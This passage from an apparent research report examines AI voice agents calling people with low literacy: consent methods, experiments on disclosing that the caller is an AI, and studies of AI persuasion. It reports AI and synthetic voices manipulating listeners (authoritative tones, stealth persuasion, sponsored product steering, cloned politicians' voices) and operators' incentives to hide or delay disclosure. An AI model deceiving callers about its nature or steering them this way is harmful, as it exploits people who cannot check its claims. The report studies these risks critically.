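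These studies don't show why so many people left. Some probably struggled with the keypad, despite the explanation. Others may have agreed out of politeness to the interviewer but felt no obligation to a recording, or may have thought they were agreeing to a conversation and left when a recording replaced the interviewer. A voice agent would remove the keypad problem but not the others. An operator that has a person obtain consent should therefore make sure the caller knows that this person is about to leave the call.

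Another trial was well placed to test whether a human helps people understand what they are agreeing to, but none of the outcomes in its registry entry measures understanding. In Bangladesh and Tanzania in 2017, researchers randomly assigned people to hear the introduction and consent request from either a call centre employee or a recording, before the same automated survey. The trial enrolled 1,511 people. According to the study plan, Gibson, Pariyo and colleagues' *Evaluation of Mechanisms to Improve Performance of Mobile Phone Surveys* (2017), the employee would also answer questions. The outcomes listed in the registry entry, Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health's *Use of Introduction Mode to Improve Interactive Voice Response Surveys* (2018), are all rates of participation and refusal.

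Most phone survey researchers treat consent mainly as a point where they lose participants, which is natural because they need large samples. As a result, a consent design can count as an improvement without anyone knowing whether participants understood what they were agreeing to.

When permission is stored under a phone number, a later call may reach someone who never gave it. Repeated surveys give a rough idea of how often this might happen. In *A study in Bangladesh, Colombia, and Uganda*, Al Kibria, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) surveyed the same phone numbers up to three times, two weeks apart, and compared the age group and gender people reported each time. Between the first two rounds, the answers matched for about 92% of completed surveys in Bangladesh and Colombia and 85% in Uganda. Some mismatches are surely keypad mistakes, but the researchers suspect that different members of a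 household sometimes answered.

### What helps patients who read little

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for longer, because ethics rules require them to make sure people understand a study before joining it. They usually get consent with a written form, so much of this work has gone into simplifying the forms.

Simplifying consent forms may be the least useful way to help people with low literacy understand them. *Improving the Informed Consent Process for Research Subjects with Low Literacy* (Tamariz, Palacio and Robert, 2013) reviewed six studies with 1,620 participants. Understanding was lowest in the two studies that made the form easier to read, and highest in the two that asked people to explain what they had heard and corrected them. Six studies with different participants and tests are not conclusive, but the result is consistent with the Colombia and Uganda trial,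 where a new introduction made no difference.

Teach-back means asking people to explain what they have heard. A nurse explains one point, such as who will see the patient's test results, and asks the patient to repeat it in their own words. If the patient leaves something out or gets it wrong, the nurse explains that part differently and asks again. The nurse can tell from the patient's answer what to correct. Asking "Do you understand?" rarely reveals this, because most people say yes.

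*Teach-back* (2020), a systematic review of the method in patient education, found benefits in 95% of the studies it covered. Such a high figure raises the possibility that failed trials went unpublished. Most of the studies also tested people immediately after they had repeated the answers aloud, and many compared teach-back with general education rather than with an equally long conversation.

There is less evidence on consent itself. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (2022) found few studies in surgery, though methods that involve interaction and feedback seemed to work better than leaflets or videos alone. *The "teach-back" method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and colleagues, 2022) found that teach-back helped in a role-played discussion of gallbladder surgery, but someone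 pretending to need an operation may listen differently from a frightened patient. Doctors also don't use the method much. In a survey that the surgical review cites, only 17% of hospital trainees routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

### A film instead of a form

For people who can't read at all, the most relevant trial comes from the Gambia, where the main local languages have no standard written form. *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* (Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues, 2015) reports on 311 adults eligible for a malaria treatment trial, more than three-quarters of whom had no formal education. Half heard the usual explanation from a trained staff member in their own language. The other half watched a film on a laptop in which staff acted out what would happen, with a voice-over in Mandinka, Fula or Wolof and animations of the side effects.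 People then signed the form or marked it with a thumbprint.

The researchers tested understanding with 26 spoken questions, some of which people had to answer in their own words. The median score was 64% after the film and 40% after the usual explanation. The film group still scored higher four weeks later. The researchers estimated that scores would take 67 days to fall below half their original level in the film group and 41 days in the other group.

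In group discussions, most people who had heard the usual explanation felt it was morally wrong to leave the trial early, while most of those who had seen the film knew they were free to leave. One of them said that people generally expect their doctors to be angry if they leave. People who had seen the film could also name side effects. One man compared the dark urine that the drug can cause to *wonjo*, a red hibiscus drink.

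One participant found the film's repetition boring, and another preferred talking face to face because it was easier to ask questions. Some ideas were also hard to explain in any form. In the pilot study, *Multimedia Informed Consent Tool for a Low Literacy African Research Population* (2014), people scored worst on questions about random assignment to treatments.

*Electronic informed consent* (2023), a review of digital consent in clinical trials, also reports large benefits from audio-visual explanations for people who could not read or write. But none of this evidence shows that sound alone would work as well. The Gambian trial had no group that heard the soundtrack without the pictures, so its results don't show how much the acting and animations contributed.

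*SUCCEED Africa* (2024), the plan for a study of people with psychosis in four African countries, has participants with low literacy listen to a recording of the information sheet in a local language. A researcher is there to answer questions, and an independent witness confirms that the participant heard everything on the sheet. The plan describes this procedure but gives no evidence that people understood the recording.

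### What would work over a phone line?

Consent by phone can work well when a human does the explaining. *Recruiting to Clinical Trials on the Telephone* (2016) reports a Danish trial that gave expectant mothers information about a study by phone or face to face. The two groups understood it about equally well, and the phone calls took less time, although the mothers were somewhat less satisfied with them. But the mothers were well educated, used to the phone and already interested in the study, so the result is weak evidence of how well a farmer with no schooling would understand a call from a stranger.

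A recorded explanation is the easiest method to move to a phone line, because the operator can translate it, test it and play the same version to everyone. But time is a serious obstacle. The Gambian film lasted 19 minutes, and the questions afterwards took another 32 minutes on average. A medical trial carries more risk than a call about caterpillars and needs a longer explanation, so an advice line could aim to convey only one or two facts. Even after an explanation much longer than callers would sit through, though, the median score in the Gambia was 64%.

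The Ugandan experts' suggestion would also work by phone, with the operator explaining first and ringing back later. This gives the person time to ask a relative, which a single call doesn't. But the operator has to reach the same person twice, which is harder on a shared phone.

Teach-back is harder to automate. A human can do it over the phone, though without seeing the listener's face. The closest an IVR system can come is a quiz with numbered options, because it doesn't take free answers. As the Ugandan results show, people can pass such a quiz by guessing. With three options per question, a caller who understood nothing would get one question right a third of the time and two questions right a ninth of the time. More questions make the check stricter but lengthen the call, and people without schooling are the most likely to drop out.

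A voice agent could in principle do teach-back properly, because the caller can answer in her own words. The agent would have to recognise her speech and judge her answer. Farm Vaidya found that ordinary software is poor at recognising farmers' speech. Judging the answer can also go wrong. Suppose the agent has explained that a company will keep the recording to improve its software, and the caller replies, "You keep it so you can help me next time." A model might accept this because it mentions keeping the recording, and the operator would then have a record that she understood when she didn't. If the model is too strict, it would make a caller repeat something she already knows until she gives up or says whatever ends the questioning.

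### AI in the consent conversation

Hospitals and researchers have begun to test language models in consent discussions. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (2026), a systematic review, found five papers on AI-assisted consent. In a randomised trial by Aydin and colleagues, patients who could ask GPT-3 questions about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, understood its risks better than patients who had the usual talk with a doctor. The two groups were about equally satisfied.

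In another study in the review, Teasdale and colleagues had members of the public and medical staff spend 15 to 20 minutes asking GPT-4 about an operation in a simulated consultation. Afterwards 86% thought the information was clear and 71% felt well enough informed to decide, but only 57% would recommend the process. Feeling informed doesn't show that people understood, since confidence and knowledge have often differed in medical consent. Participants also needed some idea of what they didn't know to ask questions for that long, and a caller who has never heard of AI may have nothing to ask.

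An AI might reduce social pressure. *RESPECT* (2026), which describes a conversational AI system for research consent, raises the possibility that people who defer to authority, or want to seem like model participants, might speak more freely to a machine. The Gambians who feared their doctors' anger would be obvious candidates. But people may also defer to an AI that speaks for a ministry or a hospital, particularly if they don't realise that the voice is artificial.

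An AI could also leave a better record of the consent conversation. *Augmenting research consent* (2024) points out that researchers rarely document these conversations, whereas a language model can produce a transcript of each one. Someone could then check whether the model gave wrong information or steered the person towards agreeing.

There appears to be little or no evidence on voice agents that obtain consent by phone from people with little schooling. Researchers could test such an agent without much difficulty by taking the design that Ali and colleagues used, adding a group that talks to a voice agent that uses teach-back, and asking everyone the same questions right after they agree. A human, or at least a separate system, should mark the answers, because an agent that has just judged a caller well informed is poorly placed to catch its own mistake.

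## What do callers do once they are told it is an AI?

Some people may hang up when they are told they are talking to an AI. If many do, a company that sells by phone earns more by leaving the notice out or rushing through it, so the hang-up rate affects how willing operators are to disclose. People with little schooling are probably the least likely to catch a rushed notice, and someone who never learns that the voice was artificial has no reason to complain.

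### A loan offer

The largest reported loss comes from an experiment at a financial services company in Asia. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a sales call from a human or a voice bot with a tightly structured script. The customers had repaid 11 of the 12 instalments on a loan, according to Leeuwis's summary for marketers, *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen*. The caller offered to renew the loan on special terms that expired in 24 hours.

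According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, some customers never learned that the caller was a bot, while others learned at the start, after the conversation or after they had bought something.

Without disclosure, the bot sold as well as the company's proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. Disclosure before the conversation cut the renewal purchase rate by 79.7%. Customers who knew it was a bot were curt and rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

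Leeuwis reports that more than 56% of customers hung up after the disclosure. Hang-ups explain only part of the drop in purchases. If 44% stayed and the group as a whole bought about a fifth of the usual number, those who stayed bought at less than half the usual rate (0.203 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.46).

Companies have a financial reason not to disclose that a caller is an AI. If an undisclosed bot sells to one person in ten and earns $50 a sale, these results imply that disclosing the AI would cost the company about $4 a call. A fine of $2,500 per call, the maximum in Utah's 2024 code, would outweigh that loss only if the authorities fined more than about one in 630 undisclosed AI calls.

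Luo and colleagues found that later disclosure reduced sales less, and Leeuwis advises companies to wait until the customer has decided. But a customer who learns about the bot after renewing her loan can no longer use that information to decide. Disclosure at that point would also be too late under the EU's AI Act.

The 79.7% figure is now mostly of historical interest because customers who had used AI before reacted less strongly, and far more people have used it since 2019. The experiment also measured sales, not whether the loans were good for the customers, so someone who hung up on a 24-hour loan offer may have lost nothing.

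The researchers seem to have had data on customers' schooling. *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset* (Sisodiya, 2025), a student's analysis of their data, lists an education variable whose lowest category is "middle school or below". It might be possible to check whether customers in that category reacted differently, although people who borrow from an internet lender can presumably read well enough to use its website.

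### A load for a truck driver

Disclosure had a much smaller negative effect in calls from YunYou Freight, a Chinese freight platform. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers to different versions of a call. A voice bot asked each driver whether he still drove a certain route and could take a load. In one version, the bot first introduced itself as "an AI customer service from YunYou Logistics".

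This notice was not very clear. In the sample calls in Xu and colleagues' online appendix, the bot then introduced itself again as "the dispatcher", as it did in the versions without disclosure. The Chinese term for "AI customer service" also translates literally as "intelligent customer service". Many Chinese customers know it as a name for automated helplines, but a driver who didn't know this could easily have taken the voice for a person's.

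The notice lowered the share of drivers who responded by about 11 percentage points, from roughly 85%. It had no measurable effect on the share who seemed interested in taking the load, which was about 35% without the notice. Both figures cover the same 10,703 drivers, so most of those who hung up were perhaps not going to take the load anyway. If so, the platform and the drivers would lose little from the notice.

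Xu and colleagues also tested a bot that spoke more like a person, using interjections such as "well" and fillers such as "uh". Without disclosure, this raised the response rate by about 7 points over the plain version. With disclosure, the response rate was about the same as for a plain bot that gave no notice. *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from Xu's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, concludes that human-like speech works about equally well with or without disclosure. That is true of interest in the loan, but in the appendix figures, disclosure still lowered the response rate by 5 or 6 points.

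The researchers think human-like speech made drivers trust the bot more. It may also have made some of them forget or doubt the notice they heard in the first few seconds, and response rates cannot distinguish these two effects. People often judge whether a voice is human by its pauses and filler words, so a short notice followed by a minute of "uh" and "mm-hmm" gives listeners conflicting evidence. Someone who didn't understand the notice has only the voice to go by. The analysis in the appendix accounts for the driver's truck, the load, the distance and previous calls, but not schooling.

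### A job interview

In a much larger experiment in the Philippines, a voice agent that was openly an AI did slightly better than human recruiters. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff for American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an interview with the AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. In another 13,396 cases, applicants could choose.

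Applicants in the first two groups received identical invitations, so those assigned to the AI learned they would be speaking to one when the call began. The voice introduced itself as Anna, the company's "AI recruiter", and told applicants they could ask for clarification. It then said that a human would review the recording and make the final decision, and that a human interviewer would ask the same questions. It paused for a reply after each part. The notice covered what the AI would and would not do, which matters more to most applicants than how it works.

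| Share of all applications | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the AI's advantage to its more thorough interviews, which covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for the human recruiters. Applicants were about equally willing to recommend the company after either kind of interview, but they found the AI less natural. Fewer reported sex discrimination after an AI interview (3.3%) than after a human one (6.0%). Only 14% of people sent the survey completed it, so these opinions are less reliable than the hiring figures.

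In 5% of the AI interviews with transcripts, the applicant said they didn't want to talk to an AI and ended the call. The notice may have put off more people than that. Applicants were unresponsive or distracted in 12% of AI interviews and 7% of human ones, and said they weren't free to talk in 14% of AI interviews and 9% of human ones. Some of them may have been politely refusing the AI, though human recruiters may also be better at keeping a distracted applicant on the line. The AI also had technical failures in 7% of its interviews, so these failures stopped at least as many interviews as open refusals did.

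Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI. This is limited evidence that they preferred talking to an AI, because it could call whenever suited them, while a human recruiter had to be available. People who came to a recruitment office in person chose the AI less often than those who applied remotely. If an applicant hadn't picked either, the AI called, explained itself and asked them to choose.

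Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower scores in written English and reasoning. They may have expected to do badly and felt less embarrassed in front of a machine, or they may have wanted the earlier appointment. This result is weak evidence about people who cannot read, because the jobs required a high school education and good English.

A follow-up described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* found that letting job applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer can leave weaker applicants worse off than assigning interviewers at random, if employers treat the choice as information about applicants. A lender or clinic that lets callers ask for a human should therefore not use the request to judge them.

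The experiment shows that a caller that discloses it is an AI can match a human when people want what it offers. It doesn't measure the effect of disclosure, because everyone who spoke to the AI heard the notice. An undisclosed AI might have done even better. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

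### Calls about cancer screening

Health calls are closer to the services discussed here, but researchers have mostly studied whether the calls work, not how patients react to being told the caller is an AI. In September 2024, an AI named Ana phoned 1,878 patients of WellSpan Health, a hospital group in Pennsylvania and Maryland, to offer a home test for bowel cancer. It spoke English or Spanish. None of the patients had an active online health profile, so email was unlikely to reach them.

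*Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities in Colorectal Cancer* (Bhimani, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports that 18.2% of the 517 Spanish speakers agreed to receive a kit, compared with 7.1% of the 1,361 English speakers. The AI also reached a larger share of the Spanish speakers, 70% compared with 53%. Among the people it reached, about 26% of Spanish speakers and 13% of English speakers accepted the kit. Calls averaged six minutes in Spanish and four in English.

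These figures are encouraging for a group with low screening rates, and they suggest that people will talk at some length with an AI that speaks their language. But Bhimani and colleagues don't report what Ana told patients about being an AI. Some may have stayed on the line because they knew and didn't mind, and others because they thought Ana was a nurse. In California, AB 3030 would require a spoken disclaimer on calls like these, so the reason patients stayed would matter to a clinic there.

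The study had no group that received calls from humans, so it cannot show whether the AI did better than a bilingual nurse would have. Bhimani and colleagues list low literacy among the known barriers to screening, but they did not measure literacy or schooling. In their adjusted analysis, Spanish speakers had about twice the odds of accepting a kit, but this comparison is less reliable than it seems because the analysis controls for the length of the call. People who accept a kit probably stay on the line to arrange delivery, so length is partly a result of accepting. The researchers don't know how many people used the kit. Hippocratic AI, which makes Ana, funded the study and employs most of its authors.

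### Calls after cataract surgery

An automated system named Dora phones some British patients three or four weeks after routine cataract surgery. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* explains that the English version follows fixed rules and asks about redness, pain, vision problems, flashing lights and floaters. A separate program then sorts patients into those with and without possible problems, and a clinician reviews the result. A planned trial in several languages will use a large language model for the conversation but keep the rule-based sorting.

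*Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a review, reports that in a study at several hospitals, Dora identified 94% of the patients who needed further care and correctly cleared 86% of those who did not. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* describes a smaller Dutch study in which the system cleared 36 patients, or 41%, a week after surgery, so a clinician might not have needed to call them back.

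The original proposal, *Safety and Acceptability of a Natural Language Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, also included plans to study whether patients found the calls acceptable. But accuracy and general satisfaction don't show how many patients would hang up after a particular notice. These patients have good reason to stay on the line because they have just had an operation, they know the hospital, and a clinician will follow up if something seems wrong. Someone with no connection to the hospital who gets an unexpected call about her eyes has none of these reasons.

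### Telephone surveys

*AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) cites research from 2000 in which 24% of people quit an automated (IVR) phone survey partway through, compared with 2% when a human interviewed them.

 

*AI Telephone Surveying* used a conversational AI to interview American adults by phone. The survey had 123 questions, partly to find out how long people would keep talking to the AI. Respondents came from an established survey panel, whose members had already agreed to take part in research. Panel members are more likely to tolerate an artificial interviewer than people who get an unexpected call, so this kind of survey is a lenient test of how the public reacts to disclosure.

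AI interviewers appeal partly because people need only a phone to take part, as *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents* (2025) points out. *Mic Drop or Data Flop* (2025) adds that some people may be more forthcoming aloud than in an online form. But for someone who can't use an online form, the useful comparison is with a human interviewer.

A planned study in Kenya will make that comparison. According to the slides for *Validating AI Voice Agent Methodologies for Behavioral Data Collection in Kenya*, researchers will randomly assign 800 people to be interviewed by phone about their confidence in vaccines, by either a human or an AI. They will count how many people they reach, how many consent and how many finish. Afterwards they will ask people whether they trusted the interviewer, felt the call was private and found it easy to understand. Reviewers at Harvard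 will rate 150 to 200 transcripts without knowing which interviews the AI conducted.

According to the slides, telling people about the AI can change how comfortable they feel and how much they reveal. But the plan is to compare an AI with a human, not an AI that discloses with one that doesn't, so if more people refuse the AI, the researchers won't know whether the notice or the voice put them off. The slides also promote the technology for "low-literacy" populations, although the planned check on who took part covers sex, age and whether people live in a town or the countryside, but not schooling.

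### Why the results differ

| Study | Reason for the call | Notice | Main result | Schooling or literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Loan renewal | None, early or late | Early notice cut purchases by 79.7% | Schooling apparently recorded |
| Xu and colleagues | Load for a truck driver | None or at the start | Notice cut responses by 11 points | Not among the control variables |
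| Jabarian and Henkel | Job interview | Always at the start | 5% openly refused the AI | Written English test |
| Bhimani and colleagues | Free cancer test | Not reported | 18.2% of Spanish and 7.1% of English speakers accepted | Not measured |
| Kenyan plan | Vaccine survey | Not varied | No results yet | Not in the planned check |

People's reasons for staying on the line probably explain much of the difference. The lender wanted to sell a loan, and its customers lost nothing by hanging up. The truck drivers might have missed paid work, but only if they wanted that load. The job applicants had asked for an interview and stood to lose a job. Fewer people seem to have left because of the AI when the call was more valuable to them.

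The quality of the AI matters too. The 2019 bot followed a rigid script, while Anna could adapt its questions to an applicant's answers. People in 2025 were also more used to AI, and Jabarian and Henkel's applicants generally expected it to benefit them. The notices differed as well, since Anna promised that a human would make the decision. These all changed at once between experiments, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

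None of these experiments involved inbound calls. A farmer who calls an advice line about caterpillars is more like the job applicants than the borrowers, because she wants something and expects an answer. She will probably put up with an AI if it helps her. An operator that calls people unexpectedly may lose more of them.

### Callers who read little

No study appears to have varied disclosure among callers with low literacy, and it is hard to guess whether they would react more or less strongly than other callers. Luo and colleagues found that experience with AI reduced the effect of disclosure, so people who have never used it might be more likely to hang up. But someone who has never heard of AI may not react to the term at all.

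If a caller doesn't react to the notice, the operator may conclude that disclosure does no harm, but the caller might not have understood it. Similarly, in the Ugandan consent trial, refusals fell without any improvement in understanding. An operator that judges a notice only by how many people stay on the line will tend to choose wording that callers ignore. A useful experiment would also ask people, shortly after the notice, who or what they think they are talking to, and compare the answers by level of schooling.

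### Should the notice wait?

Early disclosure could do harm if it drives people away from a service that would help them. In the screening study, 191 people agreed to receive a kit. Suppose they had heard no notice. Adding one would have cut that number to about 39 if it had the same effect as in the loan experiment, or to about 166 if the loss had matched the fall in responses on the freight platform. Every person who hangs up may miss an early sign of cancer, and a person with little schooling and no nearby clinic may have no other way to learn about the test. On this view, an operator should first explain why it is calling and mention the AI once the person has had a chance to hear something useful.

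This argument deserves more weight for health calls than for sales calls. A health service can plausibly claim that the person would be glad to have stayed on the line. A lender also thinks its customers would benefit from a loan, but it has a financial reason to think so. Any exception for helpful services would depend on each operator's judgement of whether its own service is helpful.

It is also uncertain how many people are lost after the notice, and the operator may be able to reduce the number. The loan and freight experiments point to very different losses, and the job interviews suggest that a competent AI may lose few people if it offers something they want. A clinic that loses many patients after the notice could improve the voice, explain the purpose of the call along with the notice, or have a nurse call back the people who hung up. The nurse's calls would cost money, but they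 would reach the patients the argument is about.

Delaying the notice can also harm the patient. Thinking she is talking to a nurse, she may describe symptoms she would not have told a computer about, and she cannot take them back once she hears the notice. If she finds out later from a neighbour, she may stop trusting the clinic's other calls, including those from real nurses. Experiments that measure only what happens on a single call would miss this loss of trust.

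Some people who hang up have understood the notice and don't want to discuss cancer with a machine. They may be making a mistake about their health, but patients who can't read have the same right as other patients to decide whom they talk to. A clinic would not normally hide a doctor's identity from patients who can read just because some of them would leave.

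## How far can a synthetic voice persuade, and when is that undue?

Callers who stay on the line after the notice hear whatever the operator wants to tell them. A farmer who cannot read has few ways to check it, so it matters how easily a voice can change what she does and when that influence becomes unfair.

### Whose advice farmers acted on

Some of the closest evidence comes from Gujarat in western India, where farmers used a phone service called Avaaj Otalo to ask questions and listen to recorded answers. *Power to the Peers* (Patel, Savani and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the service's users responded more to scientists or to other farmers.

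Staff of a local organisation wrote seven tips on subjects such as cotton pests, drip irrigation and vaccinating cattle. Two retired professors and two farmers each recorded all seven in the same words. Over two weeks, an automated system rang 277 farmers, all men, and each heard some tips from professors and some from farmers. The speaker introduced himself by his university or village, described a problem, and gave a number to ring for the solution. The farmer paid for that second call, so ringing back was a fairly serious sign of interest.

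The men rang back after 10.8% of the calls they heard from another farmer and 8.2% of those from a scientist. The gap is small and only just statistically significant. Yet in interviews with 34 of the men, 42% said they preferred advice from scientists and 19% preferred farmers. The rest valued both or had no preference.

Patel and colleagues suspect that the men gave the answer that seemed respectable, especially as they probably saw the interviewers as scientific authorities too. The men may also have found a farmer's voice on the line novel, and might still have sided with a scientist if the two had disagreed. A man who calls a number wants to hear more, but he may not go on to vaccinate his buffalo. In any case, an operator cannot learn what influences its callers just by asking them whom they trust.

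The preference for other farmers came from the better-educated men. Men with less than eight years of schooling rang back about equally often for both kinds of speaker. This is weak evidence against the common assumption that people with little schooling defer to experts, though subgroup results from a small sample are often unreliable.

All four voices were human. A company could now generate a voice with a village accent and an invented name, and callers would credit it with experience it does not have. Some of the men valued farmers for that experience, and one asked, "without experience how can I give you advice?" The same problem arose to a lesser degree in Gujarat, because the farmers were reading a script that the researchers had asked them to deliver as if it were their own. The listeners thought they had joined a trial of a new advice service. Patel and colleagues considered this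 acceptable because the tips were accurate and useful.

A regular service may influence people more than seven calls can. Another evaluation of Avaaj Otalo, IFMR LEAD's *Bridging the Last Mile*, found that the service quickly became the main source of farming information for 800 farmers who were offered it free. If such a service favoured one brand of pesticide, its users would hear the same bias every season, with few other sources to correct it.

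### Synthetic voices and human ones

OpenAI compared the persuasiveness of human and AI voices in 2024, when it released GPT-4o, an early model that could hold a fluent spoken conversation. More than 3,800 Americans heard a human or the AI try to change which party they would support. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the AI's recorded clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. A week later, hardly any effect remained. These figures are now out of date, since both the voices and the models behind them have improved a great deal.

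Newer experiments with speech show that an AI can persuade people by talking to them, but few compare it with a human speaker. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that 24 people who spoke with an AI changed their views more than a control group did. They also saw a transcript on a screen during the conversation, so the result does not isolate the effect of the voice.

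In a much larger experiment, reported in Preece's *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*, 4,300 people had actual phone conversations with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their minds on a political topic. Half the design tested the effect of gender by giving agents with the same instructions either a male or a female voice. The two were equally persuasive overall, but female voices did worse when they took positions that clashed with stereotypes about women. Listeners apparently judged the same case partly by the speaker's perceived gender.

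Tone may matter more than gender. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, had 36 people listen to female synthetic voices in Mandarin. In one task, an authoritative tone raised the share who chose the false answer the researchers were promoting from 22.7% to 77.3%. In a shopping task, it raised the share who chose the promoted product from 2.9% to 61.7%. Listeners often did not notice the manipulation, although an exaggerated tone of urgency could put them off.

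Effects that large are hard to trust when they come from 36 people in a laboratory, and the men in Gujarat were not especially drawn to the professors. But a commanding tone is different from a professor's title, and a company can adjust a synthetic voice's tone for each call without the change appearing in the transcript.

### What the large text experiments add

Most of the best evidence on AI persuasion comes from typed conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paired 6,923 people with AI models or human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The AI moved people's agreement with a policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for the debaters. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI also raised more than professional fundraisers did.

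The AI's lead came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a human length and pace, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. A phone call imposes a similar limit, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to read aloud and few callers would listen to all of it.

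This is only modestly reassuring, because the slowed-down AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world, who moved people by almost 10 points after their training. Nobody has shown that the result carries over to speech. Hackenburg and colleagues list spoken conversation as an open question, and note that other researchers found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages.

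*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study from the same line of research, also used text. In that study, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message. If speech works the same way, a voice agent will influence callers more than the recorded menu it replaces, even when the operator's aims have not changed.

The findings on accuracy are the most worrying for people who cannot look things up. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and that people were largely unable to tell them apart. In the 2025 study, the training and prompting methods that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Those participants could all read, and a caller who depends on the voice for her facts is unlikely to catch more errors than they did.

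The AI's persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again, typically ten months later. The fading limits lasting influence on opinions, but it does not undo decisions people make during the call, such as when a farmer agrees to a loan.

Opinions are also a poor guide to what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) as finding that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated. Similarly, the men in Gujarat praised scientists but rang back for farmers.

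How much a chatbot persuades depends heavily on how the subject comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it found an opening. After eight weeks, this had moved support by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the case moved it by 21. The subject never came up for 40% of the stealth group.

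A farm advice line offers many openings for commercial persuasion. A farmer who asks what to spray on her maize is asking about a choice that a pesticide maker would want to influence. An experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) gives an idea of the risk. Each of 2,012 people chose one of five books, some of them sponsored. In the least persuasive condition, 22% chose a sponsored book, about as many as random choice would produce. In the most persuasive AI condition, 61% did.

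None of these samples resembles callers with low literacy, and results from one country may not hold in another. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in typed conversations about policy, money and health. Of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. Even the Indian participants came from websites that pay people for online tasks.

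### Does knowing it is an AI protect the listener?

The best experiment on whether people discount what an AI tells them suggests that they don't, so a clear notice may not do much to protect them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people read that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some read nothing about the author.

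The messages raised support by nearly 10 points on average. Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but their support rose about as much as it did among people who saw no label. The estimated difference was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of just under 2 points. Education made no detectable difference, but older people responded less well to a message with the AI label than to one with the human label.

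The word "expert" may have helped the AI, and a written argument gives the reader time to judge it on its merits. Other studies have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human. In another, people disliked vaccine messages when they carried an AI label. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that what people think of a message is a separate question from whether it changes their minds.

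People who know they are talking to a chatbot also change their views. The participants in Velez and colleagues' open debate certainly knew they were talking to one and, according to Science Media Centre Spain, so did voters in a 2025 study in the United States, Canada and Poland.

In the Asian loan calls of 2019, by contrast, disclosure cut sales even among customers who stayed on the line. Both results could be right, because a crude sales bot is very different from a well-argued policy message. A notice lets a caller decide whether to have the conversation, which is valuable in itself. But an operator cannot count on the notice to weaken a bad argument once the caller has decided to listen, and it will help even less if the caller does not know what "AI" means.

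### Cloned politicians on the phone in India

During India's 2024 general election, campaigns used AI-cloned voices to phone voters, including many who read little. One of the country's largest business messaging companies told WIRED that campaigns had made more than 50 million of these calls in the two months before voting began, or about one for every 13 of the more than 640 million people who voted. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from a company in the business.

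The calls spread because they were cheap and sounded personal. Parties cloned local politicians' voices, and the calls cost an eighth as much as calls from human call centres, according to GNET (2024), a research network that studies extremism and technology. A supplier in Rajasthan told Outlook India that a personalised call cost about two rupees in batches of 10,000. He said voters were more likely to pay attention if a local leader rang and used their name.

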